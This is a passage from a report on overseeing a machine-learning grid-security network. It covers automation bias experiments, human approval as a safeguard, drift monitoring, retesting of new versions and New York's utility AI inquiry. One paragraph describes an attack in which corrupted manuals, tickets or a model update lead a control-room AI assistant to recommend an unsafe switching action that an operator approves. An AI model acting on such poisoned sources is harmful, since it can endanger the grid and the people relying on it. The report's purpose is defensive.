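The advice stage tests the staff as much as the network. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where it isn't reliable enough, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. The aim is therefore for operators to trust the network as far as its reliability justifies, which may mean trusting it less as well as more.

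The network's reliability varies with conditions, so no single level of trust can be right. In the earlier comparison, it missed 1% of insecure states in ordinary weather and 40% in storms. Staff who judged it by its performance over a calm spring would rely on it far too much in the first autumn storm. The screen could help by showing the network's tested miss rate for the current conditions beside each verdict.

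False alarms, by contrast, can make staff trust the network too little. If it wrongly flags 2% of secure states, it raises about 2,080 false alarms a year. Even if it also catches all 1,051 insecure states, only one alarm in three is real. Staff may reasonably learn to ignore such a screen, but they will then ignore the real alarms too. Disuse also limits what can be measured during the advice stage. Swissgrid's control room hardly used the company's recommendation tool, so the tool's advice stage can have produced only limited evidence of how people and software performed together.

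NERC, the body that sets North America's grid reliability standards, surveyed 47 industry experts about machine learning in 2024. They split almost evenly on the statement "I will know when it's not working properly". With so few respondents, the margin of error on a 50% result would be plus or minus 14 percentage points even if they had been a random sample of the industry. The split is still worrying, because staff would usually have no way to notice a wrong "secure" verdict from the invented network.

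*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, from the same year, had a larger sample of 110 experts, but it was about where machine learning could be useful. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. They studied "shadow AI", which means staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved and is unrelated to shadow operation. People at 26 of the 27 organisations described it as common, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. Nobody reported using it for a safety-critical function. The interviews covered managers' impressions of chatbots, so they provide little evidence about reliance on a grid model, but they suggest that disuse is no longer the only problem to plan for.

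Wenskovitch and colleagues tried to measure reliance directly. Their system, ACAT, uses a neural network to recommend what staff should do when the loss of one piece of equipment would push others past their limits. The method combines several measures:

- how long the person takes to put a plan into effect;
- an "action penalty" for the number and size of the changes made to the grid;
- a "system penalty" that adds up how far each component is outside its operating limits;
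- questionnaires on trust and workload;
- variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises.

The pilot demonstrated the method and gave the developers feedback on an early tool, but with only one participant it cannot show how grid staff in general respond to such advice. A low system penalty after good advice also does not show whether the person checked the advice or just accepted it, so a larger study would need to include some bad advice.

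### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system despite other information, or without looking for any. Controlled experiments have found it repeatedly.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

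Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people monitor an automatic system less well when its reliability is constant. Their volunteers steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that dealt with engine faults. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between good and bad periods. The problem largely went away when monitoring was their only task, but control room operators have other tasks too.

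Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly.

None of these people ran a power grid, and control-room staff, unlike students, train for emergencies. But the experiments contained far more errors than a good neural network would make on a grid. In the main part of the mammogram study, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Someone who sees one wrong verdict in several months is probably less alert than someone who sees several in an afternoon.

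If a safety case assumed that staff would catch 90% of wrong recommendations, but they caught only 46%, more than five times as many would get through as expected. If they caught only 20%, eight times as many would.

### When human approval is a real safeguard

A rule that a person must approve each action adds protection only if that person could realistically refuse. Refusing takes practised skill, as well as the time and independent information mentioned earlier.

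Time is the simplest to check. If the network proposes twelve actions an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can check six and has to approve or reject the other six unchecked. ERCOT expects real-time recommendations to allow "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments". Better information would help, but if decisions are faster because people check less, their approval is a weaker safeguard. The operator can set a minimum checking time for each kind of action and limit the number of proposals to match.

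Independent information must come from a source other than the network and its inputs. On the cable-burying project, the dashboard in the engineers' office could lag the sensors by up to 15 minutes, so even a skilled engineer there could not have used it to confirm a warning given three minutes before the event.

Thapa and colleagues give the example of a control room where a supplier's AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. A tired operator with too many alarms and too little time approves it. Checking the recommendation against the same manuals might only confirm it. A call to the substation or a separate calculation would be a better check.

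Staff lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that kept people in practice, then leaves them to take control when something unusual happens and the task is hardest. To counter this, the operator can switch off the network's display for some ordinary shifts and have staff assess the grid by the older routine. Staff should also practise that routine in simulated bad weather, since those are the conditions in which they would have to take over.

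Planted errors can test all three together. If staff catch all of 29 planted errors, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. The errors have to appear unannounced during normal work, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. A lock must stop anyone from carrying out the wrong action. The operator cannot learn the same thing from how often staff overrule the network, because they might never overrule it either when the network is excellent or when nobody is checking it.

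### Watching for drift

Conditions keep changing after release. The operator can detect a change quickly by monitoring the model's inputs. Monitoring its errors takes longer but shows whether the change matters.

For the inputs, one option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between recent and reference data, described earlier. When the reference data are plentiful, chance alone pushes the distance above

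1.36 / √n

about 5% of the time, where n is the number of independent new readings. A week contains 2,016 grid states, which would put the threshold at 0.03. But those states are not independent, and counting one an hour gives 168 a week and a threshold of 0.105. If the network has 300 inputs, about 15 of them will still cross that line by chance every week. Raising the threshold to 0.17 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week to about 5%.

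Even 168 may be too high, since a week of unusual weather makes every hour in it unusual. The operator should compare each week with the same season in earlier years, and expect heatwaves to set off the alarm.

To look for errors, one computer running the full calculation continuously can recheck every fourth verdict. Suppose the network misses ten insecure states a year, the most the safety case allows, and each miss is a single verdict. The rechecks would then find an average of 0.625 misses every three months. The table below gives the chance of finding three or more in that time.

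| True number of misses | Expected finds in three months | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a year, as allowed | 0.625 | 3% |
| 20 a year | 1.25 | 13% |
| 100 a year | 6.25 | 95% |

A limit of three misses therefore rarely stops a network that is performing as promised and usually catches a tenfold deterioration within three months, but a twofold deterioration would go undetected for a long time. A lower limit would catch smaller changes but stop more good networks. A limit of two, for example, would cause a false alarm in 13% of three-month periods. The operator should count each spell of misses once, because a single bad hour could otherwise reach the limit.

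### Late, missing and misleading answers

The full calculation finishes 20 minutes late and contains the same errors as the simulator, so only real equipment failures provide an independent check. If a grid loses a line 50 times a year, its operator can compare the actual flows with the calculation's predictions 50 times. The operator should do this after every failure, including those that caused no problems.

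When staff act on a correct warning, they can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If the cable-burying crew slows down after a warning and no peak occurs, the record looks the same as one for a false alarm. A model retrained on such records would learn that the conditions were harmless, much as the pneumonia network learned that asthma was protective. The grid operator can avoid this by running the full calculation on the grid's state before staff acted, and by storing the action with the result.

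Scaramuzza and Tamburri trained their model on the cables buried so far, tested it on the next one, then added that cable to the training data and repeated the process. Testing in time order gives a fairer estimate of performance under drift than mixing old and new data, and a grid operator could do the same month by month. They also tested the approach at a second wind farm with harder and more variable soil.

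Staff notice problems that no automatic test covers, such as a verdict that flickers between "secure" and "insecure" or a screen that freezes during a storm. Aviation collects reports of near misses through confidential schemes. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, has run the American scheme since 1976. A useful report on the grid network would include the time, the network's version, inputs and verdict, what staff did, and the result of the full calculation. A rise in reports may mean that the network is getting worse or that staff have become more willing to report, so the operator needs the recheck figures to tell which.

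### New versions and suppliers' updates

The operator can investigate an error only if it knows exactly what was running. The record for each version should include the parameters, the training data, the code that prepares the inputs, the decision threshold, the monitor, the simulator and the software library. Thapa and colleagues extend the list to everything an AI system depends on, including cloud providers and update channels.

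How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | All tests and proofs, the monitor's catch rate, and a period in shadow operation |
| A new decision threshold | Misses, false alarms, the monitor's catch rate, and the workload for staff |
| A new source or definition for an input | Checks on its range and units, stress tests that vary it, and a period in shadow operation |
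| New hardware or a new software library | The outputs on stored states, and any proof with little margin |
| New kinds of equipment on the grid | The simulator, then every test that relied on it |
| A supplier's update with undisclosed contents | The same as for retraining |

Suppliers will dislike the last row, but the operator cannot tell from outside whether an update corrected a label on the screen or replaced the network. The operator can require notice of every change in the contract, along with the right to keep the old version until it has finished its tests. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn about a related problem, in which products an organisation already uses gain AI features that nobody assesses.

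A new version can run in shadow operation beside the old one. If the two disagree on 0.5% of verdicts, 30 days will produce about 43 disagreements, which the full calculation can settle in about 14 hours of computing. This comparison takes little computing and shows whether the new version is worse, except for misses that both versions share. The old version should remain ready to take over again, although it may no longer suit the current inputs. For example, an earlier copy of ECMWF's weather model would presumably have produced the same "rain pox".

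Some engineers want much more frequent change. Dietterich, following Leveson, treats safety as a continuous control problem in which an organisation looks for new hazards and near misses, diagnoses them and repairs the system. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service still permits documented offline retraining, so the two positions differ over how quickly a system should change. If retesting takes four months and the grid changes every month, the approved neural network will always be out of date.

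EASA's position is better for the grid network. If the network adjusted itself every night, the previous day's tests and proofs would apply only to the old version. It would also learn from answers that are late, missing or altered by its own advice. Continual adjustment suited the French demand forecasters in the 2020 lockdown, who had prompt feedback and whose errors would usually cost money first. When retesting cannot keep up, the grid operator can narrow the operating domain at once and send the excluded states to the full calculation until a new version is ready.

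### New York's inquiry

Regulators have little information on which models utilities run, let alone which versions. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations by 16 November, along with their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The order opens an inquiry and makes no findings about whether any model works, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit.

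The order broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Both the grid network and a demand forecast would count. The risks the commission lists include fabricated output, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which covers a model that tests well but fails in unfamiliar conditions. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must also state whether each model is generative or more traditional, and will have to report twice a year.

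Most uses known so far are some distance from direct control. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid has a system that looks for spare capacity to connect large customers.

An inventory is a sensible start, but a utility could complete it without knowing whether its models still work. The twice-yearly reports would be more useful to the commission if they gave, for each model, the date of the last full retest, the share of outputs that someone rechecks, and the number of dangerous errors found. The reports may also be incomplete, because if New York's utilities resemble the Australian organisations, any list based on what the company approved will omit some of the AI in use.

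This checking costs money for as long as the model runs. EEPower's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove*, an industry commentary, argues that regulators should treat retraining and monitoring as recurring costs, like the maintenance of any other asset. It points out that American regulators set electricity prices in a way that rewards capital investment. A utility may therefore find it easier to recover the cost of a new model, plus a profit, than the wages of the people who recheck it.
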